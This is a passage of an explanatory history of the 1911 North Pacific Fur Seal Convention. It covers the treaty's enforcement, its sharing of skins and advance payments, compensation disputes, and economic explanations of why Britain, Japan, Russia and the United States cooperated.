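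The system still relied on each government to certify its own skins honestly. The Convention did not prescribe a standard mark or let one government inspect how another issued its certificates. Japan could in principle have certified skins from its ships as coming from Robben Island.

A large fraud of this kind would have been risky, because skins taken at sea, unlike those from the islands, included many from females. According to the House Committee's report, American experts examined thousands of skins from pelagic sealers and estimated that 50% to 60% of those from the open Pacific and 75% to 85% of those from the Bering Sea came from pregnant females. Such experts might well have noticed a large shipment of female skins with a Robben Island mark, but a few dozen extra skins would have been much harder to spot.

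### Indigenous hunters and sea otters

Indigenous people had hunted seals from canoes long before the schooners arrived, and Article 4 let them continue. It named Indians, Aleuts and "Ainos" (the Ainu, an indigenous people of northern Japan and the nearby islands) and also covered other indigenous people living on these coasts. They had to meet several conditions:

- They could use only canoes that moved entirely by oars, paddles or sails, with no more than five people in each.
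- No other vessel could carry the canoes or work with them.
- They had to hunt in their customary way and without firearms.
- They could not work for anyone else or hunt under a contract to deliver the skins.

Without these conditions, a schooner owner could have hired indigenous hunters, carried their canoes to the Bering Sea and called the result traditional hunting.

The American act was slightly narrower. It exempted indigenous people living on the American coast from the rules about hunting and ports, but not from the import ban. Read strictly, it let them catch a seal but not bring its skin ashore without an official mark. In practice, government agents on the reservations handled the sale of the skins, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Coast Guard Seal Patrol* (1933).

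According to the same document, several men with spears would set out in a small canoe at about five in the morning and stay at sea for roughly 24 hours. They might bring back two to five seals, but often caught none. The Coast Guard sometimes had to rescue them in bad weather. It estimated the total catch along the American and Canadian coasts at about 1,200 seals a year, roughly a tenth of what Japanese ships had taken in 1911. The hunt allowed by the exemption was therefore too small to threaten the herd.

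The convention protected sea otters less than seals. Their fur was even more valuable, and Russian hunters had depleted them in the eighteenth century before turning to seals. Under Article 5, each government agreed to stop its people from hunting sea otters more than three miles from its own shores. Sea otters usually live close to land, so each government could still set its own rules for much of their habitat.

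The convention let one party arrest another's ships only for pelagic sealing. Britain followed that limit in its order, which banned British ships from hunting sea otters in the protected waters but let only British officers arrest them for it. The United States went further and let foreign officers seize American ships for any breach of the act, including its rules on sea otters.

### Who kept watch

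Article 7 required the United States, Japan and Russia each to patrol the waters around the herd it was most interested in protecting, but only "so far as may be necessary," and each government could judge for itself how much that was. Britain had no herd and therefore no duty to patrol, but the system relied on its ban, ports and courts as much as on those of the other three.

The American patrol belonged first to the Revenue Cutter Service, a force of armed government ships, and then to its successor, the Coast Guard, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Coast Guard and Fisheries Law Enforcement* (1976). The officers' detailed instructions, *Rules for officers of naval or other public vessels of United States* (1913), were approved only on 29 October 1913, after the second sealing season under the Convention had ended, according to the Monthly Catalog, an index of American government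 publications. An executive order listed in the Monthly Catalog also gave enforcement powers to ships and officers of the Bureau of Fisheries, which managed the Pribilof herd.

Each herd remained under the control of the government that owned its breeding grounds, according to the official summary of the 1911 conference, reprinted in the editorial *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*. The Convention created no international inspectors, and no government had the right to visit another's rookeries, watch the killing there or check the number of skins. Article 8 committed all four governments to cooperate in preventing pelagic sealing, but only through measures that were "appropriate and available."

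There was no permanent secretariat either. According to the protocol at the end of the UK government's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1912), the four governments deposited their ratifications in the American archives, and the United States sent certified copies to the other three. Any party could ask for a conference to discuss extending or changing the agreement.

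The four governments also did not study the seals together. Herrington contrasts this with the halibut agreement that the United States and Canada negotiated in 1923, which set up a joint research commission. Its findings were convincing enough that in 1930 the two governments also gave it power to regulate the fishery. The fur seal treaty had no comparable body to show the parties when the rules needed changing.

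Each government counted its own seals. This could have become a serious problem, because a government that counted fewer seals than the herd's agreed minimum saved money by not having to share any skins. *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), the official American text, requires only an "official count." The United States published regular reports on the industry, such as Bower's *Alaska fishery and fur-seal industries in 1925* (1926). Other governments could read these, but they had no right to send someone to check.

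These gaps would have mattered more if the Convention had tried to regulate everything. Its main obligation was to keep ships from hunting at sea, where other governments could look for violations without entering anyone's territory.

### How well did people obey?

By 1911 Canada's fleet had almost stopped sealing. The House Committee knew of no Canadian schooner that had gone sealing that year. The Japanese fleet had at least 30 ships and took an estimated 12,700 skins, slightly more than the American government's workers took on the Pribilofs. The ban's success therefore depended mostly on whether Japan would stop its sealers.

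The convention seems to have prevented most illegal sealing. The Coast Guard reported in 1933 that there had been only "one or two minor" attempts to kill fur seals illegally since 1911. Its patrol that season had six large ships and a 125-foot patrol boat. The first ship, the *Snohomish*, met the seals off Washington State in spring and guarded them as far as the southern end of Alaska. Other ships left at intervals to follow the migration north, usually between 10 and 100 miles from the coast, and then patrolled around the Pribilofs. Crews boarded the vessels they met and searched them for sealing gear.

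This evidence is useful, but it comes from a document in which the agency responsible for preventing violations praises its own work. It also can't be quite complete. The same document mentions that some indigenous hunters had started using motorboats to tow their canoes out to sea, which broke the conditions of their exemption. The Coast Guard stopped this, apparently without counting every trip as an attempt at illegal killing.

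The patrol would also have missed some poachers, because its seven vessels could not watch the whole eastern Pacific and didn't cover the Asian side at all. But 30 schooners hunting every summer would have been very hard to overlook, especially near the Pribilofs, where the Japanese fleet had worked before the ban. The Coast Guard's claim is therefore strong evidence that large-scale pelagic sealing of the American herd had stopped, but much weaker evidence that there was no small-scale poaching.

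The herd also grew rapidly after 1911, which it could not have done if crews had still been killing large numbers of females at sea. A small illegal catch could have continued without preventing that growth.

There is little record of enforcement for the other herds or for the Convention's last eight years. Little shows how often Japanese or Russian patrols went out, how many ships they stopped, or what the two countries' courts did with anyone they caught. Russia's patrol is the most doubtful, because the 1917 revolution and the civil war that followed broke up the government that had promised it.

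## How were governments paid to give up hunting at sea?

The United States and Russia, which owned the two large herds, paid the two governments whose sealers had to stop, Britain (for Canada) and Japan, mostly in sealskins. Each owner kept 70% of the skins its workers took on land and gave away the other 30%:

| Skins taken from | United States | Canada | Japan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The American herd | 70% | 15% | 15% | none |
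| The Russian herd | none | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| The Japanese herd | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* also covered any seals that might later breed on British territory in the North Pacific, where there was no herd at the time. The other three governments would each get 10% of the skins.

Countries with no sealing ships there, such as Belgium and Germany, got nothing. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs wrote in 1912 that the sealing countries had agreed to stop in return for "a compensating interest in the skins taken by us on land." This description fits the Japanese herd less well, because the United States and Russia each received a share of it even though they had no legal sealing at sea left to give up. But the herd was tiny. If Japan took 1,000 skins on Robben Island, each of the other governments would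 get 100.

The shares were percentages "in number and value," so an owner could not keep the good skins and hand over the bad ones. The difference in price could be large. When the United States sold 3,773 Pribilof skins in London in January 1913, the best lots brought $56.60 a skin, while one lot of 13 brought $5.10 a skin.

### The dispute over compensation

Britain wanted a share of future skins and also asked the United States for money to cover what Canadian sealers said they would lose.

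According to the editorial *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, the United States argued that it should not have to pay anyone to give up a business that no longer made money and would eventually destroy itself by killing off the seals.

This was a fair description of Canadian sealing in 1911, when the fleet had almost stopped going out. It was a much weaker argument against paying Japan, whose sealing business the same editorial calls "important and profitable."

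The editorial also says that the United States had "always" taken this position, which is hard to reconcile with the cash payment in the draft agreement of 1898. The editorial itself mentions a rumor that the payment would have been at least half a million dollars. American officials had apparently been willing to buy out the Canadians while their fleet was still large, and became less willing as it shrank.

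The two sides compromised by treating the money as an advance on Canada's share of the skins. The United States would pay Britain $200,000, then keep Canada's skins until it had recovered that amount. Britain got cash at the start, and the United States avoided paying specifically to end the Canadian business.

Japan expected the same terms, as it had in 1897, and received its own $200,000 advance. To give Japan a share of the American herd, the negotiators cut Canada's share from the 20% promised in the February 1911 treaty to 15%. In exchange, Canada gained shares of the Russian and Japanese herds.

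### Why the money had to come first

The United States insisted on keeping the right to stop killing seals on land at any time. Canada and Japan were entitled to a percentage of the skins taken, so they would get nothing if the Americans took none. Canada could have given up its sealing industry in 1911 and then gone fifteen years without receiving any skins.

The advance reduced this risk. An official conference statement, which the editorial reprints, called the advance "in effect merely a loan" and said it was necessary only because the United States had reserved the right to stop the killing.

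The United States lent Britain and Japan the $200,000 on generous terms. It could recover the money only by keeping skins it would otherwise have owed them. No article required them to repay the loan in cash, so they could keep the money if the herd collapsed or Congress permanently banned killing seals.

The advance also carried no interest. The Convention set a rate of 4% a year only for some smaller annual payments. The account with both governments, printed in the US Department of Commerce's *Fur-Seal Skin Sales* (1922), confirms that officials applied the rate this way. Simple interest at 4% on the unpaid part of the advance would have cost each government roughly $45,000 by the time the advance was cleared.

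The payments were due when the Convention took effect on 15 December 1911. The United States made them on 23 September 1912, a month after Congress passed the act to carry out the Convention.

### What the United States owed each year

The American formula had different rules for good years, poor years and years without commercial killing. Their value in dollars can be estimated from the January 1913 sale in London, where the skins brought an average of $34.67 each after selling and shipping costs.

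| What happened on the Pribilofs | Owed to Canada and to Japan, each | Value at $34.67 a skin |
|---|---|---|
| Workers took 20,000 skins | 3,000 skins | about $104,000 |
| Workers took 5,000 skins | 1,000 skins | about $34,700 |
| No killing except for the islanders' own needs | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The same, with fewer than 100,000 seals in the herd | Nothing | $0 |

Canada and Japan each got 15% of the skins, but the Convention guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 in any year with commercial killing. The minimum applied whenever the total was below 6,667 skins. With a total of 5,000, for example, 15% would be only 750 skins, so each government would get 1,000 instead, raising their combined share from 30% to 40%.

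The United States soon had to apply the minimum. It credited each government with 1,000 of the skins taken in 1912, although 15% of the 3,773 sold in London would have been only 566. In 1917 workers took 1,943 skins that counted as commercial, fewer than the 2,000 that the United States credited to Canada and Japan at 1,000 each.

The third case, which Britain had worried about, was that the United States might ban all killing except what the islanders needed for food, clothing and boat skins. It would then have to pay each government $10,000 a year, less than the price of 300 skins in 1913. These payments were another loan, which the United States could recover with interest once commercial killing resumed.

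Suppose the United States had already recovered the $200,000, stopped killing for one year, and took 20,000 skins the next. It could then recover $10,400 from each government by keeping about 300 skins from each share, so Canada and Japan would each receive 2,700 skins instead of 3,000. But the United States could recover these annual payments only from the part of a share above 1,000 skins. If it took only 5,000 skins that year, it would have to deliver 1,000 to each government and wait to recover the money.

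In the fourth case, when the herd had fewer than 100,000 seals, the United States could suspend commercial killing and pay nothing until the herd recovered. The exemption applied only while the killing was suspended, so the Americans couldn't use a low count as an excuse to keep all the skins. Such a low count was a real possibility in 1911, since the official estimate for 1910 was only 132,279 seals.

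Under these rules, stopping the commercial kill in a poor year was cheaper for the United States than taking a few thousand skins. A small kill would cost it 2,000 skins, worth about $69,000, while a suspension would cost it $20,000 that it could later recover.

The United States also kept earning money from the seals during the suspension. Islanders still killed them for food, and the government sold the skins without owing Canada or Japan a share of the proceeds. The number taken rose from 2,406 in 1913 to 6,466 in 1916. Between December 1913 and October 1917, the government sold about 10,500 of these food skins for nearly $400,000 before expenses.

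The Convention allowed this because it described the $10,000 as a substitute for any share of skins. It's not clear whether the islanders needed that many more seals by 1916 or whether officials had started to value the revenue.

### How many skins repaid the advance?

At $34.67 a skin, repaying a $200,000 advance would take about 5,770 skins. If the United States had kept taking 12,006 skins a year, as it did in 1911, Canada and Japan would each have had a share of about 1,800. Each advance would have taken a little over three years to repay, and neither government would have received any skins in the meantime.

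In fact, it took seven years, because Congress suspended commercial killing in the 1912 act and did not let it resume until 1917. The account for each government went as follows:

- In September 1912 the United States advanced $200,000.
- In February 1913 it credited $34,672 for 1,000 skins from the 1912 season.
- From December 1913 to January 1918 it made five annual payments of $10,000.
- In 1919 it credited $55,900 for 1,000 skins from the 1917 season, then $35,863 and $101,848 for shares of the skins taken in 1918.
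- In early 1920 it credited another $165,822 for skins taken in 1918.

The 1919 credits paid off the advance. The credit in early 1920 covered the rest of the annual payments and about $8,200 in interest, and the United States then sent each government the remaining $135,947.

Higher prices made the debt easier to repay. The skins credited in 1919 and 1920 were worth between $55.90 and about $121 each after expenses, so each government gave up only about 3,600 skins to repay the advance, instead of 5,770. However, these later skins were sold differently. In 1913 the US government sold raw, salted skins in London. By 1919 it was paying a company in St. Louis to dress and dye them before auction, and it subtracted those costs before working out the foreign shares.

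This also departed from the text of the Convention, which called for handing over the skins on the Pribilofs and for using London prices to value any that the United States kept. Selling everything together was simpler, but it made Canada and Japan depend on American officials to run the auctions well and control the costs. Before an April 1919 auction, for example, dressing, dyeing and machining 6,220 skins cost $85,241, nearly a fifth of the $455,275 they sold for.

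### Russia and Japan promised to keep killing

Russia and Japan paid no advance, guaranteed no minimum number of skins and owed no money in years when they killed no seals. Instead, they accepted limits on their right to suspend killing. Each could suspend it on its islands only during the first five years. For the next ten, each had to kill at least 5% of all the seals on its breeding grounds every year, unless its herd fell below an agreed minimum of 18,000 for Russia or 6,500 for Japan.

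If Russia had 20,000 seals, for example, it would have to kill at least 1,000, and Canada and Japan would each receive 150 skins.

To protect the supply of breeding males, the 5% requirement applied only if it came to no more than 85% of the three-year-old males that came ashore that year. If only 1,000 came ashore on the Russian islands, the limit would be 850, so a 5% requirement of 1,000 seals would not apply. It is unclear from the text whether Russia would then have to kill 850 or could kill none.

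The duty to kill seals protected the recipients in the same way as the American payments did. Without it, Russia or Japan could have benefited from the ban on hunting at sea and let its herd grow for fifteen years while sharing nothing. The United States wanted complete freedom to suspend killing, so it had to offer money.

### Who took the risks?

The American guarantees covered only a small part of what Canada and Japan could lose from a long suspension. If the United States had stopped commercial killing for all fifteen years and the herd had stayed above 100,000, each country would have received the $200,000 advance and annual payments totaling $150,000.

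George Bowers, the head of the US Bureau of Fisheries, estimated in a letter printed by the House Committee that workers could take 262,000 skins by 1926 while leaving more than enough males for breeding. At his price of $35 a skin, a 15% share would be worth about $1.4 million, four times the guaranteed payments.

Bowers was arguing against a suspension, so he had a reason to make the lost skins look valuable. He also wrote that the whole $9.17 million would go to the US Treasury, leaving out the 30% that belonged to Canada and Japan. Even so, the guarantee would come close to replacing the lost income only if his estimate were far too high.

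Some members of Congress wanted this kind of fifteen-year ban. Frederic Lucas, a zoologist at the American Museum of Natural History, told the House Committee that it would look like "a direct attempt to evade our treaty obligations to Japan and Canada." That overstated the legal case, since the Convention expressly allowed the United States to suspend killing and specified what it would owe. But Lucas was right that the ban would come at Japan's and Canada's expense. A kill the size of 1911's would have given each government skins worth about $62,000 a year. During the suspension Congress did order, each got $10,000.

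A suspension reduced this income as well as delaying it. The most valuable skins came from young males, and a seal spared at three would have a less valuable pelt by the time killing resumed. Leaving more males alive could make up some of the loss only if it helped the herd to grow, and Bowers and most of the other experts who wrote to the committee thought it would do the opposite.

The United States also risked never recovering the advance, and it had to give away at least 2,000 skins even if a commercial season produced hardly more than that. All three governments shared the risk of a fall in fur prices, because each owned a percentage of the skins. If prices fell while the advance was outstanding, Canada and Japan would also have to give up more skins to repay it.

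### Did the Canadian sealers get the money?

The United States paid governments, and the Convention did not require those governments to pass any of the money on to the people who had lost their work. Whether to compensate those people became a separate dispute in Canada.

In June 1913, nine months after Britain received the $200,000 that the United States had advanced against future skins, the Canadian government set up a royal commission to decide how to pay it out. According to *Commission to Investigate into and Report upon Claims*, Library and Archives Canada's description of the commission's records, sealers could claim for losses from both the 1911 ban and the Paris rules of 1893. Most of the claims concerned the Paris rules, which were by then nearly twenty years old.

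The commissioner, Audette, delivered his findings in *Pelagic Sealing Commission* (1916), three years after his appointment. The sealers had a claims process, but that doesn't mean they got much from it.

Indigenous hunters also filed claims. According to Calder-Rasmussen and McKechnie (2025), Nuu-chah-nulth people from the west coast of Vancouver Island had been central to the Canadian industry. The title of their study, *Denial of compensation for marine conservation*, indicates their view that these hunters were wrongly left unpaid. The Convention still let Nuu-chah-nulth hunters use their own canoes, but they could no longer hunt for pay from a schooner.

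## Why was it in each government's interest to join and comply?

A share of the American skins gave Japan a reason to sign the Convention, but a weaker reason to obey it. If the herd recovered, Japan's share would be worth more, but hunting at sea would also be more profitable. Canada faced the same temptation. Countries outside the agreement had no share to lose, and could have sent ships to kill the seals the members were sparing.

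The best-known explanation of why this didn't happen on a large scale comes from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies how governments cooperate when nobody can force them to. His chapter on the treaty, *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation* (2003), is in the book *Environment and Statecraft*. The book assumes that governments usually look after their own interests, so a treaty works only if it changes their incentives.

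### Barrett's explanation

Barrett's slides, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, give five reasons for the treaty's success: it banned pelagic sealing, redistributed the catch, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterred entry.

The ban produced the gain that the governments then divided. Only the owners of the rookeries could now kill seals commercially. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes this as replacing open access with a "sole owner."

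Canada and Japan received shares of the skins, so they also gained from a larger herd. A government that stayed out would get no share, and its sealers could not use the members' ports or sell in their markets. A government that joined and then cheated would face the patrols and the import ban.

The closed ports and markets also applied to countries that had never hunted seals. Barrett calls this deterring entry, which means making it unprofitable for outsiders to take up an activity after the treaty's parties stop. Deterring entry matters more as a treaty succeeds. Few outsiders would have crossed an ocean to hunt the depleted herd of 1910, but a herd several times that size would have been more tempting.

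### Joining and complying

*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) distinguishes whether a government joins a treaty and stays in it (participation) from whether it keeps its promises as a member (compliance). A treaty binds only its members, so a government that can stay out or leave without losing anything has no need to cheat.

Japan had never accepted the Paris rules, so better enforcement would not have kept its crews away from the Pribilofs.

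Barrett argues that a treaty that can get countries to join and stay in gets compliance "free-of-charge." The worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, and a penalty large enough to prevent that should also prevent smaller violations. If the threat of losing its skins and markets was enough to stop Japan from sending out thirty ships, it should also have stopped Japan from openly sending three.

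This reasoning works only if the other governments notice the violation. Japan might have lost nothing if a captain secretly took a few dozen seals, so the treaty still needed patrols and official marks on the skins.

The penalty also has to be credible, meaning that the other governments would impose it. Barrett notes that punishing a country usually hurts the countries that do the punishing. Closing the market to illegal sealskins instead helped the United States and Russia, because it kept competing skins away from buyers. Britain's willingness to enforce the ban was less certain, because British fur dealers were its most obvious losers. Barrett similarly argues that the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

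Barrett argues that when an agreement has to enforce itself, payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation it can sustain. Payments help to divide a gain, but the payers still need a reason to keep paying, and the recipients need a reason not to take the money and cheat.

Payments can make a penalty easier to defend. Barrett argues that trade restrictions are acceptable against a country that is free riding, but less acceptable against one that would lose by joining. If the other governments had closed their markets to Japanese sealers and offered Japan nothing, Japan could have objected that foreign crews had destroyed its own herd and that it was now losing income to restore another country's.

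### A worked example

A simple model shows how the payments and the trade ban depended on each other. The numbers are made up and stand for what each government gains per year from the American herd. The model leaves out Russia, whose interests were much like those of the United States.

| Situation | United States | Canada | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Japan both hunt at sea | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
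| Only Canada stops | 21 | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Both stop and the herd recovers | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

If only Canada stops, Japanese crews catch most of the seals that Canadians spare. The United States gains only 1, which is too little to compensate Canada for the 5 it loses. Together, the two get 21 instead of 25, while Japan gains 4. This is why the 1911 editorial *The North Pacific Sealing Convention* called an agreement with Britain "valueless" unless Japan signed a similar one.

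If both stop, the herd recovers and yields 100. The United States can give away 30 and still have 50 more than before.

The 1911 agreement also made holding out less attractive by taking effect only if all four governments joined. Suppose instead that Japan would stop hunting even if Canada refused. Canada could then stay out and earn 9, assuming it would benefit from Japan's absence as much as Japan would from Canada's. Under the all-or-nothing condition, refusing would leave Canada with 5.

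Compliance is harder to secure after the herd has recovered. Suppose Japan's share under the agreement is worth 15, but it could earn 25 by sending its ships back to hunt seals and losing that share. It would then do better by cheating. If the other governments closed their ports and markets to its skins, however, cheating would earn it only 10. In this example, a share of 15 is enough to keep Japan in the agreement only because of the trade ban.

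The United States could instead offer larger shares. With open markets, it would have to give Canada and Japan at least 25 each, leaving itself 50. That is still more than the 20 it started with, so larger shares alone could in principle keep these two countries in the agreement. But other countries could then send ships to hunt seals and demand the same share to stop. A third country would reduce the American share to 25, and a fourth would reduce it to nothing.

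The trade ban has to cut hunting profits further for these newcomers than for Japan. Japan gives up 15 by cheating, so the ban only has to push its profit from hunting below 15. A country outside the agreement gives up nothing by hunting, so it will stay away only if hunting earns it nothing or loses money. Distance helped, because an outsider would have had a long voyage and no friendly port near the seals, while Japan could always use its own.

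A patient government might comply even without a trade ban. Suppose cheating earned Japan 25 in the first year but destroyed the agreement, so that everyone went back to the original numbers. After three years Japan would have earned 35, compared with 45 if it had kept its share.

The treaty that replaced the Convention in 1957 relied on this threat more openly, through a clause that the 1911 Convention lacked. According to FAO, if members could not agree on how to remedy a violation, any of them could give notice and end the whole agreement nine months later. FAO considers this a strong incentive to comply, since every member would lose if the agreement ended.

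Barrett argues that threats of this kind may not be credible, because carrying them out would also hurt the governments that made them. After a violation, those governments may prefer to negotiate again. In the example, they would otherwise give up a herd worth 100 a year and return to one worth 30. A government that expects them to renegotiate has less reason not to cheat. Barrett finds that this may make full cooperation impossible to sustain among three or more countries. A closed market avoids much of this problem, because the others can punish the cheater and keep the agreement among themselves.

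### How much did closing the market hurt?

In 1911 there was good reason to expect the trade ban to work, because London dominated the business. Anderson wrote in 1906 that nearly all the world's sealskins were sold there, and that London workers dressed and dyed all but a few of them. The United States was also a major buyer of the finished skins. Around 1890 its 20% import duty on them raised about $375,000 a year, which implies annual imports of nearly $1.9 million. A sealer whose skins were barred from both countries would have lost most of the market.

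When the American law of 1897 closed only one of these markets, the catch from the American herd rose. This fits Barrett's explanation, but the law also removed American competitors, which may have contributed to the rise.

At first, Japan also needed British cooperation to close its ports to foreign sealers. In 1886 Japan banned the sale of sealskins without an official stamp and asked the foreign powers to consent. Britain did not answer. Japan took the silence for agreement and seized skins from a British ship, but Britain said it had never agreed, and Japan could do nothing. Anderson dates the end of foreign jurisdiction in Japan to 1899. By 1911 Japan could close its ports to foreign sealers, which it had been unable to promise in 1897.

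Britain had its own interest in a larger herd. In the early 1890s, according to American figures, the London sealskin trade had £1 million invested in it and directly employed 2,000 to 3,000 people. The Canadian industry had about $500,000 invested, roughly a tenth as much, and employed about 600 white men and a similar number of indigenous people. By 1906 a London dealer thought fewer than 500 people still worked in the city's trade. Annual sales there had fallen from about 200,000 skins in 1891 to 65,000 in 1905.

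A recovering herd would bring London's fur firms more legal skins, which made it easier for Britain to turn away illegal ones. But this interest can't explain why Britain changed its position when it did. The London trade had been larger in the 1890s, when Britain was rejecting one American proposal after another for Canada's sake.

The trade ban had two possible gaps. A Japanese owner might have sold skins in Japan itself or in France, which was not a party to the Convention. France also had a sealskin industry, which supported 500 to 600 people in 1892. The example above therefore leaves Japan with 10 from cheating, not zero.

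London's special position also didn't last. According to the Alaska Jewish Museum's history of the trade, skins went to London for dyeing from 1870 to 1910, after which Americans learned to do most of the work. This gave the United States more control over the market, but also showed that other countries could learn the craft. If Japan had built up its own dyeing industry and found customers at home, the threat of closed markets would have weakened.

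### Why did outsiders stay away?

Sealers could also try to escape the rules by changing flags. In 1891 the British ambassador told Secretary of State Blaine that Britain worried less that other governments would reject the Paris rules than that they would refuse to let British and American patrols arrest their ships. He thought this "highly probable," because governments were so protective of their ships' freedom on the high seas.

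The Convention left this legal problem unsolved, and the governments tried to make the voyage unprofitable instead.

There was a real danger that sealers would change flags. In 1893 the American ambassador in London suggested warning Japan, Korea and Hawaii not to let sealers use their flags. In 1903 the American consul in Victoria reported that Americans really owned two of the schooners in the Canadian fleet, although American law had banned them from the business since 1897. Some owners would probably have changed flags again to avoid the 1911 ban if they had expected to make money.

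It is hard to tell how much the trade ban, rather than distance, kept away ships from countries outside the convention. In his reply to the ambassador, Blaine mentioned a German ship that had come to the Bering Sea once and never returned, at a time when anyone could sell sealskins in London. Distance alone may have kept most Europeans away, but it would not have stopped a Canadian or Japanese owner who had bought a foreign registration.

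The lack of large outside fleets after 1911 is consistent with Barrett's explanation, but it also fits the possibility that no outsiders wanted to hunt the seals. Barrett notes that this difficulty is general, because a trade restriction that works never has to be used. A successful threat therefore leaves few seized cargoes as evidence.

### Was there little left to give up?

A simpler explanation is that the sealers had already killed so many seals that stopping cost them very little. The economics of open access make this plausible. Johnston (2005), in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use*, sets out the standard model, in which hunters keep arriving until there is no profit left:

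*p × h(e, x) = c × e*

Here *e* is hunting effort, such as the number of voyages, *x* is the number of animals, *h* is the catch, *p* is the price of a skin, and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort. If the herd shrinks, each voyage brings back fewer skins, and some owners lose money and leave. Hunting then declines, and the herd may recover enough to attract them again. Johnston argues that cycles like this are more likely than extinction if hunters leave quickly enough.

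The economist James Wilen applied this kind of thinking to the seals in a 1970s study that a journal published decades later as *Common Property Resources and the Dynamics of Overexploitation* (2018). He attributes the misuse of the herd to competition within the sealing industry, and examines how the industry paid its sailors and hunters. On this view, each owner responded to the profits available, and together they drove those profits down without having to be unusually greedy or shortsighted.

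Canada fits this explanation well. During the talks of 1898, the British side asked for $750,000 to buy out the sealers, plus compensation for giving up the national right to hunt. The United States offered $500,000 and would have let the owners keep their ships. By 1906, Anderson calculated that the fleet and its equipment were worth no more than $275,000, even using the Canadians' own method. Shares in the Victoria Sealing Company sold for $12.50 when it was founded in 1900 and were on offer for $2.50 in early 1905.

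The company's accounts show how little it was earning. They also allow a comparison with what Canada might gain from a treaty:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Company's operating balance, 1902 | $11,331 |
| Company's operating balance, 1903 | $19,852 |
| Company's operating balance, 1904 | $27,950 |
| Company's operating balance, 1905 | $102,229 |
| American estimate of a 20% share of a restored herd, per year | $122,700 |

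The American estimate assumed 60,000 skins a year at about $10.22 each. That price is suspiciously low and matches the tax, bonus and rent that the leasing company owed the government on each skin, so officials seem to have counted the government's royalties instead of what a skin could sell for. At the January 1913 price of $34.67, the 15% that Canada eventually received would have been worth about $312,000 a year. But the herd was still many years from yielding 60,000 skins a year, and nobody could be sure it would recover.

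Japan's interest in the treaty is harder to explain, because its catch at sea in 1911 was about seven times the 1,800 skins a year it could at first expect from the American herd.

The gap in profit is much smaller, since Japan didn't have to pay anyone to catch its share. The Canadian company kept about 15% of its revenue after operating costs in 1904 and about a third in 1905. If Japanese owners had similar costs and sold their skins for $20 each, they would have made between $38,000 and $86,000 from the 1911 catch. Japan's share of 1,800 skins would have been worth about $62,000. These figures are rough, and Japanese costs may have been quite different, but the comparison suggests that the deal did not require a huge sacrifice from Japan even before the herd recovered. Japan's $200,000 advance would have covered between two and five years of such profits.

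Japan also saved money by ending its subsidies. By late 1905 it was reportedly paying 18 yen, or about $9, per ton of shipping each year. At that rate, subsidizing thirty 100-ton schooners would have cost about $27,000 a year, not counting crew bonuses. Johnston argues that subsidies like these keep people hunting when they would otherwise quit, which may be one reason the Japanese fleet was growing while Canada's was rotting in port.

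The depleted herd therefore helps explain why the governments could reach a deal in 1911, but it explains much less about why the deal lasted, because low profits from sealing could turn into high ones within a year. The Victoria company had an overdraft of nearly $70,000 in 1904 and then paid a 20% dividend in 1905, because the price of skins taken at sea had jumped by 40%.

After 1911 the herd grew and prices rose, which under open access should have brought the sealing ships back. They didn't return in large numbers. The First World War may have kept shipowners occupied for part of this time, but the herd kept growing long after the war ended, so neither the war nor a lack of seals fully explains why the hunters stayed away.

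### Did it help that there were only four governments?

FAO concludes that governments can deter free riding when few countries use a resource, but that this is much harder when many do. Four governments can watch each other more easily than forty can, and each of the four can see that its own cheating might ruin the agreement.

But the same four governments had failed to bring the 1897 convention into force. By 1911, three things had changed: Canada and Japan would be paid, Japan controlled its own ports, and the Canadian sealing industry was worth much less.

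Other small agreements have also achieved little. FAO quotes Caldwell, a scholar of environmental policy, who judged in 1984 that the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970, except the one on fur seals, had probably made little difference to the state of wildlife and fisheries. This is a sweeping opinion, not a measurement. But many of those agreements covered a single region and had only a few members, so if Caldwell is even roughly right, having few members was not enough to make an agreement work.

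The treaty also helped keep the number of governments involved at four. Any country with a coast could register a sealing ship. If the trade ban had failed and ships had arrived under other flags, the agreement would soon have had to satisfy more than four governments.

### Did the United States push it through?

The United States did more than any other government to keep the talks going, and *The North Pacific Sealing Convention* gives it most of the credit, praising it for pressing the issue "persistently and patiently." But the United States had been equally persistent in the 1890s without success, so persistence doesn't explain why the governments agreed in 1911.

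Some Americans wanted harsher pressure. According to Anderson, a Senate committee recommended around 1904 that if talks failed, the government should be allowed to cut the number of surplus females on the Pribilofs to 10,000. That would have left foreign sealers with little to hunt. Other governments had some reason to think this was a bluff, because it would also have wrecked the American herd, but by then the seals were costing the United States more than they earned. The government never carried out the plan.

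The final terms suggest that the United States bought the other governments' agreement rather than threatening them into it. It gave up 30% of its skins and lent money that it might never recover. Its wealth mattered, and its large share of the benefits made the agreement worth paying for even though it also helped others. In the worked example, the United States receives 50 of the 70 gained from cooperation. Barrett's explanation already includes this kind of American influence.

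### Did Britain change its mind about the science?

The same editorial says that Britain had come to accept the American view that pelagic sealing was wasteful and would destroy the herd's commercial value. If so, this change of view might be why Britain signed.

The timing also counts against this explanation. British and Canadian experts had already accepted much of the American case in 1897. *The Fur-Seals*, a British naturalist's article in the Fortnightly Review after the investigations of the previous two summers, took the American case seriously and called the dispute "simply a problem of statistical biology." But Britain rejected the proposed ban a few months later and refused a much smaller change in 1905.

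Hickling's legal history of the dispute, *The Alaskan Fur-Seal Crisis* (2023), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the editorial. He finds that the governments never agreed on what had caused the decline, but did agree on a way to move private money out of sealing and share the income from the herd. His account deserves more weight because the editorial appeared in 1911 and favored the American side. Both can be partly right, though, since British officials could have accepted that killing females at sea was harmful while still blaming killing on land for some of the damage.

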